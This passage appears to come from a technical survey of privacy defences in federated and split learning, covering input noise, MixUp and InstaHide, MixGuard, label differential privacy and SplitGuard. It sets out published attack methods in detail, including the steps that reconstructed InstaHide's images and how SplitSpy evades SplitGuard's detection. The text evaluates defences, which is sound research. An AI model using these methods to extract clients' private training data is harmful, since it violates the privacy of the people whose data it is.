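A client can also alter its data before training starts. Every gradient or activation it sends then depends on the altered data, so even a perfect reconstruction returns only the altered version. Gong and colleagues ran their ARES attack against a defence called ATS, which searches for transformations of the training images that make reconstruction harder. On batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, the attack recovered nearly exact copies of the transformed images, scoring 86.8 decibels. The client's privacy depends on how much of the original an attacker can work out from the altered version.

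### What a formal guarantee costs

A client can give an image its own DP guarantee by applying the Gaussian mechanism to the pixels. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance between two images, from all black to all white, is √3,072, or about 55.4. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the textbook formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 · 55.4, or about 268, on every pixel value. The exact condition lowers this to a little over 200. At ε = 10 it gives about 28, which is still 28 times the full range of a pixel value.

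A model can learn very little from images this noisy. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of each class, and averaging the noisy versions of all 5,000 would reduce the noise from 268 to 3.8 per pixel, still almost four times the difference between black and white. A narrower guarantee, which hides only the differences between similar images, still requires too much noise. For images that differ by 0.1 at each pixel, the noise at ε = 1 is about 27.

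If the client adds noise to an image once and never uses the original again, the privacy guarantee covers everything it later computes from the noisy image, no matter how many rounds it trains for or what parameters an active server sends. But noise on the pixels doesn't protect the label. If the client instead adds noise to gradients or activations, each new message adds to the privacy loss.

### Noise that a model can tolerate

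Networks can learn from images with much weaker noise, such as a standard deviation of 0.1. At that level, the ε for telling an all-black image from an all-white one is about 156,000, so the noise provides practically no privacy guarantee for the picture as a whole.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to pixel values between 0 and 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.01, which is a PSNR of 20 decibels. An attacker who recovers the noisy image perfectly therefore has a 20-decibel copy of the original before removing any noise. In a flat area such as a clear sky, averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise and raises the PSNR there to 26 decibels.

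If the client draws new noise for each pass through the data, the attacker can also average the copies. The average of n copies has an error of 0.01/n, so its PSNR is

20 + 10·log₁₀(n)

Averaging ten noisy copies of an image gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, and averaging 100 gives 40, leaving an error of about 0.01 per pixel. The attacker has to know which copies show the same image, but this is easy at such a low noise level because two noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image typically differ by about 0.14 per pixel, while two different images differ by about 0.37. Using the same noisy copy of each image throughout training prevents the averaging, though the attacker can still denoise that copy.

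These figures assume that the attacker recovers each noisy image perfectly. The exact attacks on fully connected layers come close to that, but attacks that search for a matching image often fail for reasons other than the noise, which makes experiments with input noise hard to interpret. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, compared uniform noise with their own targeted version, using the same arrangement of nine simulated hospitals as Hatamizadeh and colleagues. In the targeted version, each client fine-tunes a GAN to imitate an attacker, adds more noise where the GAN copies the image well, and reduces it in areas that matter for the diagnosis. The table shows the results on chest X-rays against a GAN-based attack.

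| Noise on the images | Model's F1 score | Attack's PSNR | Attack's SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 15.1 | 0.486 |
| Weak, uniform | 0.953 | 14.9 | 0.377 |
| Strong, uniform | 0.867 | 13.3 | 0.204 |
| Targeted | 0.967 | 11.4 | 0.286 |

Targeted noise looks like the best compromise here, but the attack already worked poorly without any defence. Against an attack that searches over pixels, targeted noise left PSNR at about 17.1 decibels but lowered SSIM from 0.531 to 0.384. The client also calculates the noise pattern from the image instead of drawing it at random, so the method has no DP guarantee. Jiang and colleagues say the pattern is difficult to reverse unless the attacker knows how the client made it, but an attacker might well know that. When they tried the method on photographs of faces, the model's performance dropped sharply.

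### Blending images with MixUp and InstaHide

MixUp, a 2017 technique for making models generalise better, trains a network on blends of two images, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportions. It is attractive as a privacy defence because it reduces accuracy only slightly.

MixUp can be effective against attackers who have only the finished model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested it against attacks that reconstruct typical faces from a trained face-recognition model. MixUp gave lower attack accuracy than seven other defences in seven of eight settings, and reduced the model's accuracy by at most 4.11%. But a server in federated or split learning receives messages about individual blends, which contain much more information about particular images than the finished model does.

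InstaHide, a 2020 scheme, adds a second step. After blending k images with random weights, the client flips the sign of each pixel value at random. In the version that uses public images, two of the k images are private and the rest come from a large public collection. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, and four images have the values 0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.6 at one position. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the blend is 0.28, and the client uses either 0.28 or −0.28. The result looks like static to a person, but a network can still learn from it.

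### How an attack undid InstaHide

InstaHide's designers published a challenge consisting of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones, with k = 6. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour. Each private image was part of about 100 encodings, and the attack combines them. The attacker

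1. takes the absolute value of every pixel, so that 0.28 and −0.28 become the same;
2. trains a network on other images to judge whether two encodings share a private image;
3. uses these judgements to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image, and assigns each encoding to two groups;
4. reads the mixing weights from the blended labels;
5. searches for the 100 images that best explain all the encodings, treating the public images as noise.

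The network in step 2 was right 91% of the time. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, was right 96% of the time. Averaging the absolute values within each group is enough to give a recognisable picture, for the same reason that averaging works on repeated noise, and step 5 makes the picture much clearer.

Neither blending more images nor encoding each image only once helps much. Blending more images adds more public content, but the sum of many unrelated images behaves more like ordinary random noise, which suits step 5. Carlini and colleagues expect the attack to work even with k above 100. For images encoded only once, they trained a GAN to restore the missing signs, then repeatedly subtracted whichever public image most resembled the blend. With k = 4, this identified all three public images in 69% of cases. When it did and the signs were also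 right, the remainder was a nearly perfect copy of the private image. This second attack requires the attacker to have the public collection.

They also proved limits on every scheme that encodes data and then trains on it in the ordinary way. One proof starts from the premise that a good encoding lets a network learn to answer many yes-or-no questions about an image. An attacker can train a classifier for each question and run them all on an encoding. Together, the answers show which of two images the client encoded. This limits how well an encoding can hide its source, but doesn't by itself show that an attacker can reconstruct an unknown image.

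### Mixing against gradient attacks

The attack on InstaHide started from the encodings, whereas a federated server receives only gradients computed from them. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested the complete process, starting from the gradients. Four of the five researchers had designed InstaHide. They first found that the code for the *Inverting Gradients* attack gave the attacker the private batch's normalisation statistics and labels. Without the true statistics, the attack couldn't produce a recognisable ImageNet photograph, even with estimated ones. Without the labels, its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 batches also got worse.

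When they tested defences, however, they let the attacker keep both advantages. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 50 images. They tested MixUp and a version of InstaHide that blends only private images. Against both, the attacker recovered blends from 20 passes through the data, then separated them using the last step of the attack by Carlini and colleagues. The attacker also knew which images each blend contained and in what proportions. They also tested gradient pruning, in which the client sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero. The table gives the average LPIPS error, where higher means a worse reconstruction.

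| Defence | Test accuracy | Batch of 1 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pruning 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MixUp, k = 4 | 92.3% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| MixUp, k = 6 | 90.4% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| InstaHide, k = 4 | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| InstaHide, k = 4, and pruning 90% | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

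With batches of 16, the attacker reconstructed better images when the client used MixUp than when it used no defence, probably because the attack on MixUp combined 20 passes while the attack on the undefended client used a single step. InstaHide protected the images better, but Huang and colleagues could still make out the structure of some of them at a batch size of 32. Only InstaHide with pruning made the images almost unrecognisable, and it lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. Huang and colleagues judged the results partly by eye. Under the limit of 0.1 that Du and colleagues use, every average in the table would count as a failed attack, including those without a defence.

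They also argue that attacking InstaHide takes a lot of computation. They estimate that recovering a single image takes 934 GPU-hours if the client has 5,000 images and about 4.2 million if it has 500,000, compared with a quarter of an hour without a defence. But the attack recovers the whole dataset along the way, so the average per image is only about 0.19 GPU-hours for the smaller dataset and 8.4 for the larger. Nearly all of the 4.2 million GPU-hours comes from comparing every encoding with every other, which a faster clustering method might avoid.

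The estimates also assume that the server recovers the encodings by gradient matching. If the network begins with a fully connected layer, an exact attack could recover much cleaner encodings far faster.

### Mixing inside a split network

In split learning, the client can mix activations instead of pixels. This can also improve the model by giving it more varied examples. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning with Vision Transformers using Patch-Wise Random and Noisy CutMix* reports that a small vision transformer reached an accuracy of 57.1% without mixing, 71.0% with MixUp and 75.6% with CutMix, which combines patches from different images. The error of a decoder trained to reconstruct the images rose from 0.0056 without mixing to 0.035 with MixUp and 0.043 with CutMix. *Differentially Private CutMix for Split Learning with Vision Transformer* (2022) also found that images were easier to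 reconstruct with MixUp than with the other mixing methods, because every part of the blend still contains some of each image.

Shuffling the mixed patches raised the decoder's error to 0.125. *Visual Transformer Meets CutMix for Improved Accuracy, Communication Efficiency, and Data Privacy* (2022) reports about 22 times less leakage from shuffled patches than from ordinary activations, but such ratios can mislead. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.125 is about twice the error from guessing a plain grey square, so the decoder probably hadn't learned to handle the shuffling. An attacker who first put the patches back in order might do much better.

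MixGuard is a recent version for language models, from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*. It uses the U-shaped arrangement. For each private text, the client

1. inserts secret random tokens into the text;
2. runs it through its first layers together with several other texts;
3. sends the server several blends of the resulting activations, with secret weights chosen so that one combination of the blends equals the private text's activations;
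4. applies the same combination to the server's outputs, and corrects the result with a small calibration network trained on public text;
5. adds noise to the gradient it sends back.

The correction in step 4 is necessary because the server's layers aren't linear, so separating the outputs gives only an approximate answer.

Chen and colleagues compared MixGuard with simple mixing and with DP-Forward, which adds noise to activations. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The attack columns give ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the recovered and original texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The SIP attack inverts the activations, and the TAG attack matches gradients.

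| Task | Defence | Model's accuracy | SIP | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | None | 0.838 | 0.622 | 0.452 |
| CoLA | DP-Forward | 0.786 | 0.392 | 0.387 |
| CoLA | Simple mixing | 0.498 | 0.456 | 0.390 |
| CoLA | MixGuard | 0.846 | 0.135 | 0.240 |
| GSM8K | None | 0.469 | 0.760 | 0.743 |
| GSM8K | DP-Forward | 0.467 | 0.570 | 0.740 |
| GSM8K | Simple mixing | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.481 |
| GSM8K | MixGuard | 0.455 | 0.042 | 0.303 |

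MixGuard gave by far the best results in these tests, but needed about three times the computation and five times the communication of undefended split learning. Much of its protection may come from components other than the mixing. On CoLA, where the client inserted no secret tokens, removing the calibration network raised the SIP attack's score from 0.135 to 0.594, almost the same as with no defence, even though the client still sent mixed activations. On GSM8K, removing only the secret tokens raised the score from 0.042 to 0.267.

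Chen and colleagues also trained attacks specifically against MixGuard, using simulated secret weights. The best of these scored 0.26 on CoLA and 0.29 on GSM8K, well above SIP's scores but still far too low for a readable copy.

A different attack might do better by exploiting step 3, because some combination of the blends equals the private activations exactly. With three blends, as in some of the experiments, the activations for each token must lie in a three-dimensional space that the server can calculate. Each token has about 2,000 activations, so those of a wrong token would almost never be close to that space by chance. A server with the public version of the client's layers could therefore test candidate tokens one by one, as Politis and Pappas did with GPT-2. It wouldn't need the secret weights. Chen and colleagues did not try this test, which fine-tuning and rounding would make less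 exact. The recovered text would include the secret tokens, but a reader could probably pick out many of the random words.

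## Noisy training labels

A client can randomise its labels before training and leave its inputs unchanged. When a label has only a few possible values, this gives a formal privacy guarantee with far less noise than pixels would need. The guarantee covers only the labels, and even for labels it is easy to misread.

### Label DP and randomised response

A training method satisfies (ε, δ)-label differential privacy (label DP) if it meets the usual DP condition for every pair of datasets that differ only in the label of one example. The guarantee therefore treats the inputs as public. This suits advertising, where the platform already has the inputs and only the clicks are secret.

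Randomised response is the simplest way to meet the condition. With two classes, the client keeps each true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise, so it keeps 73% of labels at ε = 1 and 52% at ε = 0.1. With K classes, the client keeps each label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other classes, chosen uniformly at random. For ten classes, it keeps 23% of labels at ε = 1 and 11% at ε = 0.1.

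A network can still learn from noisy labels because the errors partly cancel over many similar examples. The client has to randomise each label once and reuse the result. If it drew a new label for every pass through the data, an attacker who saw 11 draws at ε = 1 could take the more common label and be right 95% of the time.

### A strong guarantee and a successful attack

*Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examines an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker runs the trained model on the training inputs and takes its predictions as the labels. The table compares the model's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images with the share of training labels the attack recovered.

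| Training method | Test, ε = 1 | Attack, ε = 1 | Test, ε = 0.1 | Attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 61.5% | 61.9% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Same, with a prior from similar data | 75.4% | 75.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Same, with a prior from other data | 89.5% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| PATE-FM (a vote among several models) | 92.4% | 92.1% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| ALIBI (Laplace noise on labels, then denoising) | 67.5% | 69.6% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

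At ε = 0.1, a very strong privacy guarantee, the attack still recovered 86.9% of the private labels when the model was trained with one method. That method used a pretrained model as a prior to pick the likely classes for each image, and randomised the label only among those. Against methods without such a prior, the attack's accuracy fell close to the 10% that guessing achieves. Most of the 86.9% must therefore have come from the prior, which contained none of the private labels. The attack was also no more accurate on training images than the model was on new ones, so there is little sign that the model had memorised anyone's label.

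Wu and colleagues prove that under label differential privacy with any ε and δ above zero, no limit below 100% on the accuracy of label inference attacks holds for every dataset. If an image fully determines its label, an attacker who knows the rule can label every image correctly without seeing the model.

The theorem also holds for an attacker who starts with no such knowledge. Suppose half the inputs are +1, labelled "yes", and half are −1, labelled "no". The client applies randomised response, and the model predicts the more common noisy label in each half. At ε = 0.1, with 10,000 examples in each half, about 5,250 noisy labels per half are correct, give or take 50. The majority is almost certainly right, so the model's predictions reveal all 20,000 true labels. With only 100 examples in each half, each majority would be right about 70% of the time.

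### The advantage over a label-blind guess

Label DP limits the attacker's advantage, which is the difference between the attack's accuracy and the accuracy of the best guess from the inputs alone. The proof treats each example separately.

1. Replace its label with a fixed value before training. The result then contains nothing about the true label, so no attack can beat the best label-blind guess.
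2. Put the true label back. With δ = 0, this changes the probability that the attack succeeds by at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

The advantage is therefore at most 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and 5 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.9 points, so the bound guarantees almost no protection. The bound can be loose. With two equally likely classes and uninformative inputs, an attacker who sees the noisy label directly at ε = 1 guesses the true label correctly 73% of the time, an advantage of 23 points, or half the limit.

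The proof assumes that each label is independent of the other examples. This assumption may fail if, for example, several records describe the same user, because the other records then help reveal the missing label.

Odds are often more useful for judging the risk to a single person. If an attacker initially believes there is a 3% chance that a user clicked, label DP at ε = 1 lets the odds grow by a factor of at most 2.7, so the attacker's estimate can rise to no more than 8%.

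In split learning, too, much of an attack's success can come from what the inputs reveal about the labels. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the feature party inferred labels with an AUC of 0.75 at ε = 0.5. If the inputs were unrelated to the labels and the privacy guarantee at that ε covered all the messages, no attack could exceed an AUC of 0.62.

### Which measure matters

Wu and colleagues argue that accurate guesses alone are not a privacy violation. If a model learns that a certain kind of user tends to click, it will predict a click for a similar user whose label it never saw. Leaving one person's label out of training would barely change that prediction, so that person loses little privacy by taking part.

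This answer is good for someone deciding whether to contribute a record, but less satisfying for an advertiser deciding whether to train a model with a platform at all. The label-blind guess in the definition comes from the best possible classifier, which a real attacker may not have. In the example with inputs of +1 and −1, the attacker goes from knowing nothing to knowing every label, but the advantage is zero because someone who already knew the rule could have done as well. The advertiser cares about the attacker's total accuracy, which can be reduced only by withholding the model or making it less accurate.

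Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, also compare the attacker with one who sees only the inputs, using an additive measure and a multiplicative one. The choice of measure matters for rare labels, where a rise from 3% to 8% is a small difference but a large ratio. In their experiments, methods with a DP guarantee matched or beat more heuristic ones on the trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

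An attack's measured success can also help check a claimed ε. An audit converts it into a lower bound on the true privacy loss, which can expose mistakes in the code. The attack in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) can run entirely after training.

The measures can give very different results on click data. Wu and colleagues used a million records from Criteo, in which about 97% of users did not click. At ε = 2, the attack still got about 97% of the labels right by predicting "no click" for nearly everyone. When they weighted the two classes equally, the attack did worse than their estimate of the best label-blind guess.

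But at ε = 2 or below, none of the models was useful. Their log loss, an error score that penalises confident wrong probabilities, was worse than the 0.135 from always predicting a 3% chance of a click. Plain randomised response scored 0.360 at ε = 1. Much of this error comes from the noise changing the apparent click rate. Flipping 27% of the labels raises the rate from 3% to 28%, and a model that always predicted 28% would also score 0.360. Correcting for the noise lowered the loss to 0.177, still worse than always predicting 3%. Yang and colleagues found only a small drop in performance at ε = 1 on similar data, but they measured AUC, which depends on the ranking of users and is unaffected by this shift.

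### Noise on numerical labels

*Label Inference Attack against Split Learning under Regression Setting* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attacks labels that are numbers, such as house prices. The attacker replays the training with a stand-in for the label party's layers, much as ExPLoit does for classes, but also knows up to about 1% of the true labels. In a test on 400 Boston house prices between 5 and 50, the attacker knew four prices and estimated the prices with an average error of 2.31, compared with 7.54 for a stand-in trained only on the four known prices.

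Xie and colleagues then added Laplace noise with a scale equal to the highest label divided by ε. At ε = 1, the noise added to a Boston house price has an average size of 50, equal to the highest price in the dataset. They tested values of ε from 0.1 to 25 and found that the noise made both the attack and the model worse.

In *Defending Label Inference Attacks in Split Learning under Regression Setting*, Qiu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) rescaled the labels to a standard deviation of 1 and added Laplace noise of scale 1. They also proposed label extension, which replaces each label with a list of numbers, one of which is the true label. The other numbers are noise in the random version and the network's own current outputs in the model-based version. The table shows the model's average absolute error on test data, which a good defence keeps low, and the attack's average absolute error on the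 training labels, which it keeps high.

| Defence | Boston, model | Boston, attack | California, model | California, attack | Power plant, model | Power plant, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Laplace noise on labels | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Random label extension | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Model-based extension | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
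| Always guessing the average | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Adding Laplace noise to the labels roughly doubled the model's error, but the attack still did better than guessing the average. It was also more accurate than the noisy labels themselves, which are off by 1 on average. A network trained on noisy labels smooths out some of the noise, which helps the attacker as well as the model.

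As described, model-based extension shouldn't hide anything, although it looks almost ideal. The extra labels equal the network's outputs, so they add nothing to the loss or the returned gradient, and the feature party receives the same gradient as without a defence, apart from a constant factor. Qiu and colleagues argue that the attacker has more unknowns than equations, but they count the extra labels among the unknowns. An attacker who ignored those labels could run the original attack. The attack's poor results may mean only that it looked for the whole extended list of labels or didn't allow for the constant factor.

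The finished model can also reveal the labels. On the Boston training data, the model trained with this defence had an average error of 0.10. If the label party shares its predictions, the feature party can learn the labels to within that average error without attacking the gradients.

### Training on fake classes

SecDT, a defence by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Fake Labels*, hides the true classes among a larger number of invented ones. With two true classes and eight fake ones, "click" might correspond to fake classes 1, 4, 5 and 8, and "no click" to the others. The label party

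1. gives each example a random fake class from the set for its true class;
2. adds some random noise to the label, to hide the number of fake classes;
3. trains the network on these labels, rescaling each returned gradient to the average length in its batch;
4. adds up the predicted probabilities within each set to get a prediction for the true class.

Step 3 removes the differences in length that the norm attack depends on. Step 4 preserves the model's accuracy, which on MNIST was 97.6% with the summation and 72.4% without it. The table gives the AUC of four attacks on advertising data, including a spectral attack based on the main direction in which the activations vary.

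| Dataset | Norm | Direction | Spectral | Model completion | Model's own AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.766–0.781 |
| Avazu | 0.525 | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.634 | 0.748–0.769 |

These are good results against existing attacks, but they come without a DP guarantee. A fake class determines the true one, so the protection depends on keeping the sets secret. The original signal also remains in the gradient, because the slopes for the outputs in each set add up to the predicted probability of that true class minus the true label, as in ordinary training. An attacker might therefore sort the gradients into groups and use one known example from each group to work out the group's true class.

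Jiang and colleagues tested one attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker tried to find the number of fake classes by clustering the gradients. This was easy without the noise in step 2 but rarely worked with it. The test doesn't show whether such an attacker could recover the true labels.

The MNIST results suggest that the model-completion attack was weak. It got only 16.9% of the labels right, whereas Gao and Zhang's comparison network got 51% after training on only ten labelled images, one of each digit. An attacker with ten such images would have done better by training a network on them alone than by using the split network.

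### Why the inputs stay exposed

Adding noise to the labels does not change the activations that a client sends in the same training step, because the client computes them as f_c(x), from its layers and the input, without using the label. A server that knows those layers can invert the activations just as it could without the noise. When the client later uses the trained model, there is no training label to randomise.

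In federated learning, the label does affect the message, but dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient in a fully connected first layer returns the input whatever the label is. For example, suppose a classifier has a single neuron, the record is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the predicted probability p is 0.3. The slope c is p − y, where y is the label the client used.

| Label used | c | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
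|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label, 1 | −0.7 | (−0.14, −0.35, −0.63) | −0.7 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) |
| Flipped label, 0 | 0.3 | (0.06, 0.15, 0.27) | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) |

The label also doesn't affect which first-layer neurons an example activates in that step, so the attacks that isolate examples in a batch work as before. The peeling attack tests each candidate record under every possible label, so it would find a match under the noisy label.

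A wrong label can make an input easier to recover. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99. With the true label, c is −0.01, so a little gradient noise or rounding could make the division very inaccurate. With the flipped label, c is 0.99, and the same noise affects the result far less. Clipping would reduce this difference but might not remove it.

Label noise also changes which examples in a batch share a label. Eloul, Silavong and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, show why this matters in a classifier with one fully connected layer. In an untrained network with ten classes, every predicted probability is about 0.1. If a batch contains two records with different labels, the ratio for the first record's class is

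(−0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂) / (−0.9 + 0.1) = 1.125·x₁ − 0.125·x₂

This ratio is already close to the first record, and almost equal to it when there are thousands of classes, as in face recognition. If the two records share a label, the ratio is their average. Eloul and colleagues therefore suggest filling each batch with examples of one class, which made reconstruction harder in their tests with little loss of accuracy.

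Randomised response would partly undo that defence. If a client's batch has four images, all from one of ten classes, noise at ε = 1 gives them four different labels 45% of the time. That would also help search attacks, which struggle to separate images with the same label. If the four images start with different labels, the noise could instead create repeats and hinder the attacker.

### Searches that also fit the label

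Gradient matching needs the label that produced the gradient, which is the noisy label when clients use randomised response. DLG searches for this label together with the image, while iDLG's sign rule recovers it from the last layer's gradient. Either way, the attacker can reconstruct the image without knowing the true label. In split federated learning, clients send both activations and parameter updates. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) points out that a search can use both.

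Labels that spread probability over several classes do break the sign rule, since the slope for the true class can then be positive. Label smoothing produces such labels by moving some probability from the true class to all the others, and MixUp does so by blending two labels. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, recover them from the gradient of a single example. For class r, the last layer's weight gradient is

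g_r = (p_r − y_r)·a

where a is the list of activations entering the layer. The attacker guesses the number λ that turns g_r back into a, runs λ·g_r through the layer to get the predicted probabilities, and calculates the label that would explain all the gradients. Many values of λ give a valid label, so the attacker needs to know what kind of label to expect. With smoothing, for instance, all entries except the largest should be equal.

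With that knowledge, the method recovered at least 97.6% of smoothed and blended labels on three image datasets, using a ResNet-50. Independent noise on every entry of the label would leave no such pattern. But the gradient g_r is a scaled copy of a even when λ is unknown. In a single-layer network, a is the image, so the attacker would know everything about the image except its brightness and whether it is a negative. If the layer has a bias, dividing g_r by the corresponding bias gradient gives the exact scale too.

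Once an attacker has the image, the noise may no longer protect the label. Wu and colleagues point out that someone can guess the class of a CIFAR-10 image 10% of the time without knowing anything about it, but more than 80% of the time after seeing it. This doesn't count as a privacy loss under label DP, which treats the inputs as already known to the attacker. Ordinary DP protects both the image and the label, and Wu and colleagues prove that it limits how much better an attacker can do than by guessing from the class frequencies alone.

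### Indirect effects through the weights

Noisy labels change what the network learns, which might change how much an attacker can reconstruct from later messages. No published experiment seems to measure input reconstruction while a client randomises its labels, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

Noisy labels may do little to prevent reconstruction. Attacks on untrained networks show that a client's layers can expose images even when they have learned little. Noise might weaken PCAT and SDAR by making the server's layers less useful to the attacker, but FORA and UnSplit don't use labels to reconstruct images.

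In federated learning, noisy labels may keep gradients large for longer. With two classes and ε = 1, a model that has learned the noisy labels without memorising them gives probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.73. The factor p − y is then at least 0.27 in magnitude for every example, however long training lasts. With clean labels, this factor can shrink almost to zero, which makes exact recovery more sensitive to noise.

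Label noise doesn't disrupt FSHA, the hijacking attack on split learning, because its loss doesn't use the labels.

### Wrong labels as an alarm

FSHA's loss doesn't use labels, which gives the client a way to detect the attack. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) have the client occasionally send a batch with random labels. An honest server's gradients for this batch push the model away from what it has learned, so they should be larger than usual and point in a different direction. A hijacking server's gradients should look the same as for any other batch.

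The client collects the gradients at its first layer into a fake set F and a regular set R, and splits R at random into R₁ and R₂. It then computes

S = [θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

where θ is the angle between the sums of two sets and d is the difference between their average lengths. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The second product measures how much regular gradients vary anyway. A sigmoid turns S into a score between 0 and 1, and in the experiments a score below 0.9 suggested an attack.

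Erdoğan and colleagues made about 10% of batches fake and ran each test 100 times during the first pass through the data. The fast rule starts early and uses the latest score. The voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and follows the majority of the groups. Both rules detected FSHA in every run, but they differed in false alarms and in how early they detected the attack.

| Dataset | Fast, false alarms | Fast, detection point | Voting, false alarms | Voting, detection point |
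|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

Detection is harder on CIFAR-100 because a model that classifies poorly reacts less to random labels. Under the fast rule, the attacker reconstructed little more than static. The voting rule gave it more time, but its CIFAR images still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals. Adding noise to the client's weight updates slows FSHA, which would give the client more time to detect the attack.

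The client discards the updates from fake batches, but an honest server can't distinguish these batches from real ones, so it trains on them too. This reduced accuracy only slightly in the tests. After three passes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% with fully random fake batches and 64.2% without them. The fake batches increased the time per pass from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds.

A server that averaged the hijacking loss with the real one was still caught every time. SplitSpy, an attack by Fu and colleagues, evades SplitGuard by identifying the examples with fake labels. The server also trains an honest model and picks out the 10% to 40% of examples whose labels that model predicts worst, with the share depending on the model's accuracy. It returns honest gradients for those examples and hijacking gradients for the rest. Under this attack, SplitGuard's scores were as high as in honest training, and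 sample reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had an SSIM of about 0.67. Ordinary FSHA reached only 0.09 before SplitGuard stopped it. If the client keeps its labels private, the server can first infer them from the gradients.

Randomised response would probably make SplitGuard less sensitive. With ten classes and ε = 1, 77% of the labels in a regular batch are already wrong, compared with 90% in a fully random one, so an honest server would treat the two similarly. Neither randomised response nor SplitGuard affects a passive server, which Cihangiroglu and colleagues consider the main practical threat because hijacking is detectable.
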